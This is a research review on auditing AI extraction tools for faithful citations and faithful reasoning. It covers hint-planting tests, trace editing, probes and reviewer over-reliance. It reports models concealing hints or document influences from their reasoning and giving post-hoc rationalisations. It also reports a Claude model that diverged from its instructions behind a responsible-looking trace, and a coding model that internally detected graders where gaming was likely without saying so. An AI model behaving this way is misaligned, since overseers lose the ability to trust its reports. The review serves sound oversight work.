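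These agents had to find their own sources, whereas an AI given a single trial report can't cite the wrong paper. It can still cite the wrong table, and an organisation has to measure how often that happens with its own documents.

### Whether the model used the source it cites

A model may give an answer it learned in training and then cite a passage that agrees. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for Germany's capital, answers "Berlin", and cites a document containing that answer. The citation is correct whether or not the model used the document. They call the citation faithful only if the document also influenced the answer.

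The difference matters to an overseer who relies on the AI's record, because an AI that fills in details of famous trials from memory could do well on a test of famous trials and badly on obscure ones.

Wallat and colleagues had the model Command R+ answer questions from five retrieved passages. They then copied a few words from a statement in its answer into a passage it had not cited for that statement, and ran the model again. A model that cites passages for their meaning should ignore the added words. Command R+ cited the altered passage for the statement 12% of the time when the passage came from a random document, 57% when the model had judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the answer already cited the passage for something else.

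These rates are probably too high to apply generally. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control run without the planted words. For relevant but uncited passages, the rate was 14.0% on the question set that Wallat and colleagues had used, and between 2.9% and 14.8% across four sets. When the answer already cited a passage elsewhere, the model cited it again 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time in the control run, so the planted words had not caused those citations. The original 55% had no such control, but the studies also used different models, so the missing control doesn't explain the whole gap.

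Both experiments show that matching words can influence which source a model cites, but they don't show where the answer came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested that more directly in *Cited but Unused* by replacing a value, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, and one that gave the original value had relied on memory. Six small open models relied on memory for 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that the test could classify. The share depended on how implausible the false date was. For one model, it was 8.5% when the date was two to five years off and 17.6% when it was more than a century off. The four larger models included citations in at least 89% of the answers they gave from memory.

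An overseer can use this test by changing 28 to 31 in a copy of the trial report and running the extraction again. If the AI still reports 28, it didn't take the number from the table. The overseer has to edit every place where the figure appears or can be worked out, including totals and diagrams. Abbas and colleagues at first left the titles of passages unchanged, which roughly doubled the rates they measured.

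### How errors add up in long explanations

An explanation with many claims can easily contain an error even if the AI is reliable on each one. Suppose an explanation makes eight claims, and each has a 97% chance of being supported by the source. If errors are independent, the chance that all eight are supported is 0.97⁸, or about 78%, so more than one such explanation in five would contain at least one unsupported claim.

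Errors within an explanation are unlikely to be independent, though. If the AI reads the wrong table, every figure it takes from that table may be wrong. Suppose this makes all eight claims unsupported in 2% of explanations, while other errors occur independently at a rate that keeps 97% of all claims supported. About 90% of explanations are then free of errors. That share could range from 76%, if no explanation contained more than one error, to 97%, if the claims in each explanation were either all supported or all unsupported. The average explanation contains 0.24 unsupported claims in every case, so when errors are correlated, fewer explanations contain errors, but those that do contain more of them on average.

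The usefulness of a spot check depends on whether errors occur together. If the claims are either all correct or all wrong, checking any one of them exposes a faulty explanation. If errors are independent, checking one random claim in a faulty explanation finds an error only about 14% of the time.

Correlation between claims in the same explanation also makes a sample less informative than it looks. A checker who reads 100 explanations with eight claims each makes 800 judgements, but if the claims in each explanation were always all correct or all incorrect, those judgements would be no more informative than 100. Khan and Bhuyan allow for this by using the question, rather than the claim, as the unit when they calculate margins of error. An overseer should likewise use the explanation as the unit.

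### Accurate quotations that mislead

Suppose one column records how many patients died. The AI enters 0 and quotes the trial report: "No patient died during the treatment period." The quotation is exact and the page number is right. But eight pages later, the report lists three deaths in the month after treatment ended, which count under the review's protocol. The correct entry is therefore 3, even though citation recall and precision are both 100%.

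A checker who starts from the quotation has no reason to turn to the later page, so the independent search should start from the column's question and be done by someone who has not seen the AI's answer. For deaths, they would read the patient flow diagram, the table of side effects and the follow-up section, and search the text for words such as "died" and "fatal". They write down their own entry before comparing it with the AI's. If they have found something that changes the entry and the explanation doesn't mention it, they record an omission. The results should include the share of explanations with such an omission, alongside recall and precision.

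This part of the procedure takes the most time, about as long as filling in the entry by hand. It also has the least research behind it. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) names selective citation as a problem for future work. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should display contradictory evidence instead of downplaying it, but an agent can only display contradictions it has detected.

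### What automatic checkers can do

An automatic support checker is a model that checks whether a passage supports a claim. It can do much of the third step, but it can't do the fourth if it is given only the cited passage.

Goo and colleagues tested five checkers on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had already labelled. The two columns below correspond to a human reviewer's correct-acceptance rate and error-catching rate.

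| Checker | Supported citations accepted | Unsupported citations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

If 50 of 1,000 citations were unsupported, AttrScore-3B would, at these rates, catch 27 of the 50 and wrongly flag 95 supported citations. GPT-4o would catch 46 and wrongly flag 513. An audit that counted flags would report an error rate of 12.2% with AttrScore-3B and 55.9% with GPT-4o, when the true rate is 5%.

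If a checker flags a share *r* of all citations, catches a share *c* of the unsupported ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the supported ones, the true error rate is (*r* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*). For AttrScore-3B, this is (0.122 − 0.10) / (0.54 − 0.10), which gives back the 5%. The correction works only if *c* and *f* were measured on similar material. Checkers flagged from about 3% to about 18% of the citations that AI systems had actually written. The 3% came from AttrScore-3B, and putting it into the formula with the rates above gives a negative number, so the checker's rates clearly differ between the two kinds of text. When one checker flagged a citation, another accepted it between 60% and 80% of the time.

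Stronger models are better at catching errors but can still reject many good citations. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many of them deliberately corrupted. The models caught about 86% of the subtlest changes, such as a half-truth or an understated number, and nearly all reversed statements. They also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that did support their claims. All the pairs came from a single artificial document.

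Results from November 2026 are better. The automatic auditors in *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system for writing papers, caught every planted miscitation and every overstated claim in three repetitions, with two false alarms. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), leading models checked their own earlier claims that a cited paper had already answered a research question. Leaving out GPT-6 Astra's answers, they rejected 25 of 28 wrong claims (89%), but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 73% to 96%.

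Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. In one test, Goo and colleagues used wrong passages from elsewhere in the same paper, and set a checker's threshold so that it caught 90% of the unsupported citations. At that threshold, it caught only 37% of the claims that people had labelled as unsupported, where the cited passage was on topic. An overseer who tests a checker should therefore plant errors like the ones the AI makes, such as leaving "before week 12" out of a claim about withdrawals.

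Goo and colleagues warn that cutting off the passage given to the checker after a fixed length inflates the apparent error rate several times over. Small checkers can also miss a plain contradiction. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, the models gave dates from memory that no longer appeared in the cited passages. The standard checkers did no better than chance at distinguishing these answers from the others, though a person comparing the two dates would have seen the mismatch.

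For now, a checker is most useful for deciding what people should read first. They should read every citation it flags and a random sample of those it accepts, since only that sample can show how many errors it misses.

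## Checking that the reasoning shown is the reasoning used

An explanation can report its sources accurately and still describe reasoning that did not produce the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates faithfulness to the model's actual process from plausibility (how coherent an explanation seems to people) and utility (how far it helps them reach their goal). Source audits and reviewers' ratings don't measure faithfulness to the process. Measuring it requires separate tests, which take work, so an overseer should first ask whether the reviewers need this kind of faithfulness.

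### When the process matters

Readers often don't need to know whether the reasoning an AI shows is the reasoning it used because, as Fok and Weld argued, a rationalisation is enough if the reader can use it to verify the answer. An AI might flag "37% of 12 patients" as impossible because it has memorised a published correction to the report, and only afterwards add the arithmetic, that 4 of 12 is 33% and 5 of 12 is 42%. The arithmetic would still prove that the figure is wrong.

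How the AI reached its answer matters when the reader trusts the answer because the AI seems to have been careful. The AI might justify its entry of 212 by writing, "I checked the flow diagram, the withdrawals table and the follow-up section, and found no withdrawals after week 12." The reviewer can't confirm from the explanation that the AI did this, but accepts the claim because the search sounds thorough. If the AI wrote that sentence without using those sections, the reviewer is relying on a search that didn't happen.

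This check also matters when a hidden influence affects which evidence the AI presents. Suppose a report counts side effects twice, once among all patients who started the drug and once among those who finished the course. The AI's folder also contains the grant application, in which the team predicted that patients would tolerate the drug well, and this leads the AI to choose the second, lower count. The AI quotes the report accurately and gives a respectable reason for its choice, but the reviewer doesn't know that the grant application determined it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes something similar in tests of Claude. The model was told to stay faithful to its sources but carried out a safety evaluation instead, and its trace looked like responsible reasoning to anyone who had not seen the original instruction.

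Faithful reasoning can still be wrong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and incorrect answers, although the model tended to be less certain of its less faithful answers. A good result on the tests below therefore can't replace a measured error rate.

### Planting a hint

The most common test plants a clue and looks for it in the explanation. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in four steps:

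1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example by attributing that option to a Stanford professor.
3. Count the hint as an influence if the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Among those cases, count how many reasoning traces acknowledge the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They planted biases, such as a pattern in where the correct answers appeared, and found that models followed these without mentioning them in their written reasoning. Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the planted hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. VentureBeat reports that even when the hint claimed the answer came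 from unauthorised access to a system, Claude mentioned it only 41% of the time.

Young found higher rates. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers it had changed, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, and the judge that read the traces may have been more lenient. Judging the same traces a different way raised the overall rate to 82.6%. A rate from this test therefore means little unless we know which hints and which judge produced it.

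How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on its type. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed unauthorised access to an answer key, but only 35.5% of those that said the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. A team gives an extraction tool something like the second hint whenever it reruns the tool with an old draft of the table in the folder. Models may mention helpful hints even less often. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, using 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

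The test closest to document work places the influence in the material a model retrieves. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on contested matters, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, along with cues about what the user would prefer. The cues appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output, such as a batch of retrieved emails, and either stated the preference outright or implied it.

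When an answer followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to record the decision to tailor it if the sign of that preference had come through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. The rates may not carry over to extraction, because the questions were matters of opinion and the test required a stated decision to tailor the answer, not just a mention of the preference. But the direction was the same in every model, and an extraction tool gets nearly all its information from documents.

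Asking for more disclosure did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap between the two routes widened in four models and narrowed in seven, but in four of those seven it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message. A simpler precaution is to give the AI only the trial report and the protocol, so that no grant application or old draft can influence it.

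If other material has to stay in the folder, an overseer can run the test on it. *CRoS* (2026) recommends planting wrong answers as hints and using only questions the model gets right without the hint, so that a changed answer is more likely to be due to the hint. It also uses open-ended questions, because a model can pick a multiple-choice option by guessing. Suppose an overseer takes 200 entries the AI fills in correctly and puts a wrong figure for each into an old draft of the table. Suppose the AI then switches to the planted figure in 40 of them, and 14 of those 40 explanations mention the draft.

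The AI followed the draft in 20% of entries and disclosed this in 35% of those cases, so a hidden influence changed 0.20 × (1 − 0.35), or 13%, of all entries. This figure is more useful than the disclosure rate, because undisclosed influence does little harm if it is rare. The disclosure rate is also imprecise. It is based on only 40 changed entries, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 50%.

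### Editing the reasoning

Another test is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues ran this test on Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. In our example, an overseer would change "28 withdrew" to "38 withdrew" in the trace and let the model continue. If it answers 202, it used the written figure. If it still answers 212, it may have ignored its own text, or it may have gone back to the report and corrected the error.

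Cutting the trace short is a less ambiguous test. If the model already answers 212 before it has written down any withdrawals, it did not need the rest of the trace. The rest could still accurately describe how the model got its answer, since it may have done the same subtraction internally.

Lanham and colleagues found that the influence of the written reasoning varied a great deal between tasks and seemed to weaken as models became larger and more capable, as *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts. Ye and colleagues (2026) found that the text of a reasoning trace had less and less influence on the answer after about 70% to 85% of its length, as Young describes in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). A reviewer who skips to the end of a long trace may therefore be reading the part that influenced the answer least.

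Overseers can run these tests only if they can edit the raw trace and have the model continue from it. This is possible with open-weight models, but not with a service that returns only a summary.

### Tasks that need written steps

A language model does a limited amount of computation before it produces each word. To get through a long calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so at least part of the actual calculation must be in the text. This explains a finding from earlier research, reported in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* likewise describes evidence that answers depend more on the written steps when the problem requires a lot of computation and when developers have trained the model specifically to reason.

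Most data extraction is not like this. A current model can read 28 from a table and subtract it from 240 without writing anything down, so the trace for that entry might play no part in the answer. Combining the averages and standard deviations of four subgroups takes several steps, so the trace is more likely to contain the calculation the model used. But a skilled reviewer can check that calculation on the page anyway. The reviewer has to rely on the AI's process for questions such as which table it chose and whether it searched the follow-up section, and the model rarely needs to write down steps for these.

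However, VentureBeat reports that the models in Anthropic's 2025 test were less likely to mention hints on harder questions. This is probably because a model can copy a suggested answer without any reasoning, even when solving the problem may take pages of it. Difficulty therefore makes the trace informative only if the model has no such shortcut.

New model designs may weaken the link between a task's difficulty and the steps a model writes out. Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that repeats internal processing and makes the model's reasoning traces harder to read than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor and concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading it.

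### Predicting answers to altered questions

The hint test works only on models that follow hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that the test will lose its value as models improve. This has not happened yet, since the models that Gema and colleagues tested followed the planted preferences in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on how the preferences were given to them. Mayne and colleagues instead use a test that doesn't require the model to misbehave. If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case.

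*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the procedure. A predictor, either a person or another model, sees a question, the model's answer and an altered version of the question, then predicts the model's answer to the altered version. The predictor then predicts again with the model's explanation in view. The tester compares both predictions with the model's actual answer to the altered question.

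Mayne and colleagues express the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation closes 9 of the 30 missing points, or 30% of the gap. Researchers applied this measure to 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. A typical question described a patient and asked whether the patient had heart disease, and the altered version changed one or two details. Every model's explanations helped, closing between 11% and 37% of the gap. The conclusion was the same when predictors read reasoning traces instead of explanations.

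This is evidence that explanations carry information about how models behave, but much of the benefit may come from a sensible account of why any model might give that answer, rather than from the model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different developer's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations closed 35.9% of the gap and the substitutes closed 31.7%. Across the five families, the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

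Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. No reader could have detected the problem from the first explanation, which was a good argument for the choice.

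Other results are mixed. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), which used both people and models as predictors, also reported a positive result, according to Mayne and colleagues. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The paper suggests that its tasks may explain why its results differ. The benefit also varied by task in Mayne and colleagues' study, where explanations closed 43% of the gap on diabetes questions but only 6% on moral dilemmas.

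An overseer should therefore run the test on the organisation's own documents. If the AI explains that "completed" means "did not withdraw", the overseer can edit a copy of the report so that nine patients stop the drug but attend the final visit. Colleagues then predict the AI's new entry, half of them with the explanation and half without. The explanation implies that the nine still count as having completed, so if the AI leaves them out, it is not following the rule it stated.

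### What a summary leaves out

A summary can omit an influence that appears in the full reasoning trace. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the hidden reasoning of Claude models on programming problems was about five times as long as the summary users saw, and that some summaries left out the substance of the reasoning. Summaries are meant to be shorter, so their length matters less than whether they keep the statements a reviewer needs.

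No large study has yet counted how often summaries leave out such statements, but Young's second study compares traces with the final answers that users read. It covers 10,506 answers that followed a misleading hint and searches both the trace and the answer for words related to the hint.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Trace and final answer | 32.4% |
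| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone reading the trace could have found a reference to the hint in 88% of cases, compared with 33% for someone reading only the answer. This gap varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers, whereas for Qwen3.5-27B the reference was in the trace but not the answer in only 20% of cases. The true gap may be smaller than the table shows, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear by chance in a trace thousands of words long.

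These were full answers rather than summaries, and a summariser might keep more or less than the answer does. An overseer should therefore run the hint test on the text that reviewers will see. If the summary of an entry doesn't mention the old draft, the effect on the reviewer is the same whether the model or the summariser left it out, but whoever fixes the problem needs to know which it was, because a better summary can't restore what was never in the trace.

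### Looking inside the model

All the tests so far use what a model writes to infer how it reached its answer. Researchers with access to the model's weights can also examine its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They often use a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise a property of the model's state from these numbers.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) shows how to build a probe for this purpose. Its models solved some problems step by step. For others, the researchers gave them the correct answer and told them to write convincing reasoning that led to it. The probe learned to distinguish the two kinds of reasoning from the models' activations alone. The researchers removed the instruction from the text before recording the activations, since otherwise the probe could have detected the instruction instead.

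Probes can show when a model settled on its answer. Young describes work by Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models often commit to an answer early and then keep generating reasoning that doesn't affect it. In the example of the claimed search, a probe might show that the model had settled on 212 before it wrote about the follow-up section.

Activations can also reveal an influence that the text omits. Digital Applied (2026) reports an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In training tasks where a coding model had a high risk of gaming its grader, about 24% of episodes contained internal signs that the model had detected a grader. The written reasoning almost never mentioned this, so a person who read every trace in full would have missed nearly all of these cases.

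A probe's reading is an inference, and it can be wrong on material unlike the probe's training examples. Nobody has shown that a probe can tell whether an extraction model actually searched a trial report for later withdrawals. Customers of closed models can't examine the activations, so they depend on what the developer publishes. They can still plant hints and alter documents, because those tests only require running the tool on their own files.

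## Choosing between explanations, quoted evidence and full sources

Reviewers may catch fewer of an AI's errors when they read its explanations than when they read a few quoted sentences, even if the explanations report their sources accurately and describe the AI's real reasoning. Researchers have tested this by giving some people explanations and others evidence, then counting how many of the AI's mistakes each group caught. Most of these experiments use fact-checking instead of data extraction, but the two tasks are similar because in both the reader has to decide whether the evidence supports a short statement.

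### ChatGPT's explanations against Wikipedia passages

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. People had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to try to fool others. One claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

Sixteen workers saw only the claims. Another 16 also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program retrieved for each claim. A third group of 16 saw ChatGPT's verdict with its short explanation based on the same paragraphs, and a fourth group of 16 saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The rest read arguments for both verdicts. ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

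| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Across all claims, people with explanations were right 74% of the time and people with passages 73%. Checking a claim took 1.0 minute with an explanation and 2.5 minutes with passages. An organisation that looked only at average accuracy and speed would choose explanations and miss that, when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people who had no help. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so the wrong ones apparently didn't make them suspicious.

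Suppose these rates applied to a table of 1,000 entries with 80 errors. Reviewers would miss 52 errors with explanations and 37 with passages. Explanations would save 25 hours of reading and nearly 4 hours of looking up correct entries. At ten hours per missed error, the 15 extra missed errors would add 150 hours.

When readers who had only the explanation overruled a wrong verdict, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself (41% of cases). They would not have that clue with a model whose wrong explanations are consistent. Readers who had both the explanation and the passages usually relied on the passages.

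Passages can leave out evidence that the reader needs. For 18.5% of the claims, the ten paragraphs lacked at least one necessary sentence, and both ChatGPT and the readers did worse on those claims. The quotation about 28 withdrawals has the same problem.

The experiment was small and used a 2023 model. The people given passages never saw ChatGPT's verdict, so the gap between 35% and 54% combines the effect of the verdict with the effect of the explanation. A reviewer of extracted data always sees the AI's answer, so a test closer to that work would show it to every participant.

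### Links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran such a test with 308 adults in the US. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta's answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to web pages, or with both the explanation and the links. Each person saw each of these four formats twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

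| What came with the AI's answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) lists several other studies with the same result. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation to the links removed most of their benefit. People scored 23.1% with both, close to the 21.8% they scored with only the answer.

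People also couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones. They rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale, and responses with explanations scored 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Reviewers' ratings of explanations therefore can't replace a count of the errors the reviewers catch.

The percentages in the last column are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. The wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones. The differences between the rows are more useful than the percentages themselves.

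Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, though the researchers hadn't planted the contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make Brazil's share roughly half. People reached the right answer 30.3% of the time with contradictory explanations and 16.7% with consistent ones. Only three questions were involved, so the questions may account for some of the difference. In extraction, this clue would not help with the entry of 212, because its explanation is consistent.

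### Ten ways to present a fact-check

The experiment by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind is the most useful of these studies for an overseer because it separates the parts of an explanation that the others combine. Most of its raters had help from the AI fact-checker, which split each of Gemini's sentences into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, wrote its reasoning about each claim, and gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

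The fact-checker's output always had the same structure, so the researchers could show or hide each part. They ran ten conditions, and raters in all of them could search the web. One condition gave raters no other help, eight showed different parts of the output, sometimes with a confidence score, and one showed opposing arguments. Each condition had about 72 raters, who judged about 36 sentences each, and nobody took part in more than one condition.

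The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the fact-checker's accuracy of 60.5%.

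Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved raters' overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but raters then caught far fewer of its mistakes. Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw only its overall verdict and a confidence score.

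The quotations seem to matter. Raters who saw the search results without selected quotations did no better than raters with no help (68.7% overall), perhaps because they ignored a long list of results. An AI can therefore help by finding the relevant sentences, even if reviewers are better off without its opinion of them.

Warnings and a bonus didn't prevent over-reliance either. The display warned raters in several places that its contents could be misleading. In a separate test, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Among raters without help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI had misjudged from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

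This seems to conflict with the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which a larger bonus reduced over-reliance. Perhaps the bonus helped there because anyone who looked harder could see every error. Someone who reads a paragraph of reasoning more carefully may still miss an error in it.

In the experiment, quotations improved raters' judgement but didn't save them time. Every form of help made raters slower than they were without any, and quotations slowed them more than some of the other displays did.

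The study also leaves some doubt about the size of the benefit. With so few raters per condition, it could easily have missed a loss of five percentage points on the sentences the AI got wrong. The researchers compared nine forms of help with no help at all. If none had any effect, the chance that at least one would differ from no help as much as the quotations did (p = 0.023) could be as high as 19%. The benefit also disappeared in a later round, when the raters had more practice.

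Finally, these were the sentences on which the AI did worst. Adding the reasoning and verdicts to the quotations gained about 7 points when the AI was right and lost about 19 when it was wrong. If those figures held for easier sentences, the fuller display would have the higher average whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Choosing a display by that average would be the same mistake as judging Ben by his overall score.

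### An experiment that found no added harm

*Show me the evidence* looks more encouraging for explanations. In its experiment, 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Everyone saw each verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage, and could click to open two evidence documents in the same window. They then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. The AI was wrong on four of the claims.

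One group saw no explanation, another saw an explanation of the verdict, and the rest saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain.

| Explanation shown | Opened all the evidence | Accepted right verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the AI's certainty | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Far fewer people opened everything when they had an explanation, so the explanations clearly replaced some of the reading. Yet the differences in how often people accepted the AI's verdicts were small enough to be due to chance. Sun adds that people often used the documents to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less, so the people who most needed to check may have been the least inclined to.

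### Why the results differ

In the other three experiments, people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes when they had evidence and an explanation than when they had evidence alone. The gap was 11 points for Si and colleagues, 9 for Kim and colleagues, and about 19 for the DeepMind raters, whose explanations included verdicts. In *Show me the evidence*, the share of mistakes people caught was 4 points lower with an explanation of the verdict and 3 points higher with an explanation of the AI's certainty.

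Easy access to the evidence may be part of the reason. The documents were one click away, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants had to leave the page and search a website for the relevant fact. But easy access can't be the whole explanation, because Si and colleagues showed participants the passages on screen, and the DeepMind raters also saw quotations.

The explanations were also unusual in that they pointed to particular parts of the documents and described how each part had affected the verdict or the AI's certainty. For the windmill claim, the explanation of the verdict quoted the statement behind the claim, that a windmill on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. A reader could compare those words with the document, which should make a misreading easier to spot but would not reveal a passage that the AI had left out.

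The option to do more research probably matters too, because it changes what counts as an error. In *Show me the evidence*, participants who doubted the AI but didn't know the answer could choose more research, which counted as catching the mistake if the AI was wrong. In the DeepMind experiment, raters who said they couldn't confidently assess a sentence were marked wrong. Extraction is closer to *Show me the evidence* here, because a doubtful reviewer can reject an entry and look it up. However, participants lost nothing by choosing more research, and those without an explanation declined 27% of the right verdicts. At that rate, reviewers of a table with 920 right entries would look up about 250 of them unnecessarily, which would take 12.5 hours.

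Another difference is that even the comparison group, which got no explanations, saw the AI's verdict and its certainty. The DeepMind raters over-relied on the AI when they saw only a verdict and a confidence score, so this group may also have accepted more wrong verdicts than it would have without the AI. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because nobody judged the claims unaided.

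But the disagreement may be due to chance, because the experiment was too small to settle the matter. Only four claims had wrong verdicts, so one unusually weak explanation could have changed the average noticeably. By comparison, Si and colleagues used 200 claims and Jain and colleagues used 280 sentences. Even if we ignore the small number of claims and treat every judgement as independent, explanations of the verdict could have lowered acceptance of wrong verdicts by up to 4 points or raised it by up to 12. That range includes a 9-point increase, which would be as large as the loss in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

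*Show me the evidence* gives overseers good reasons to put the evidence in the same window, build explanations around quotations, and let reviewers say that they are unsure. It does not prove that explanations are harmless.

### How often people open the source

The experiments also show that when sources are merely available, people vary widely in how often they open them. In *Show me the evidence*, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Kim and colleagues' participants clicked at least one link in only 22% to 28% of the tasks that offered links, depending on the type of response. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a link, while 45 did so every time they could.

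Even people whose task is to judge accuracy may ignore the references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots but didn't mention the references to them. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, and even then they clicked on only about 12% of them and hovered over about 22%. They were still satisfied with most of the systems. The sample is tiny, but the students' task was much like a reviewer's.

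In everyday use, the rate at which people open cited sources can be close to zero. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI-written summary above the search results, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. This shows how rarely people follow links when they have no particular reason to. It is a poor estimate for paid reviewers, though, because the analysis counted only the first three sources and people searching Google have not agreed to check anything.

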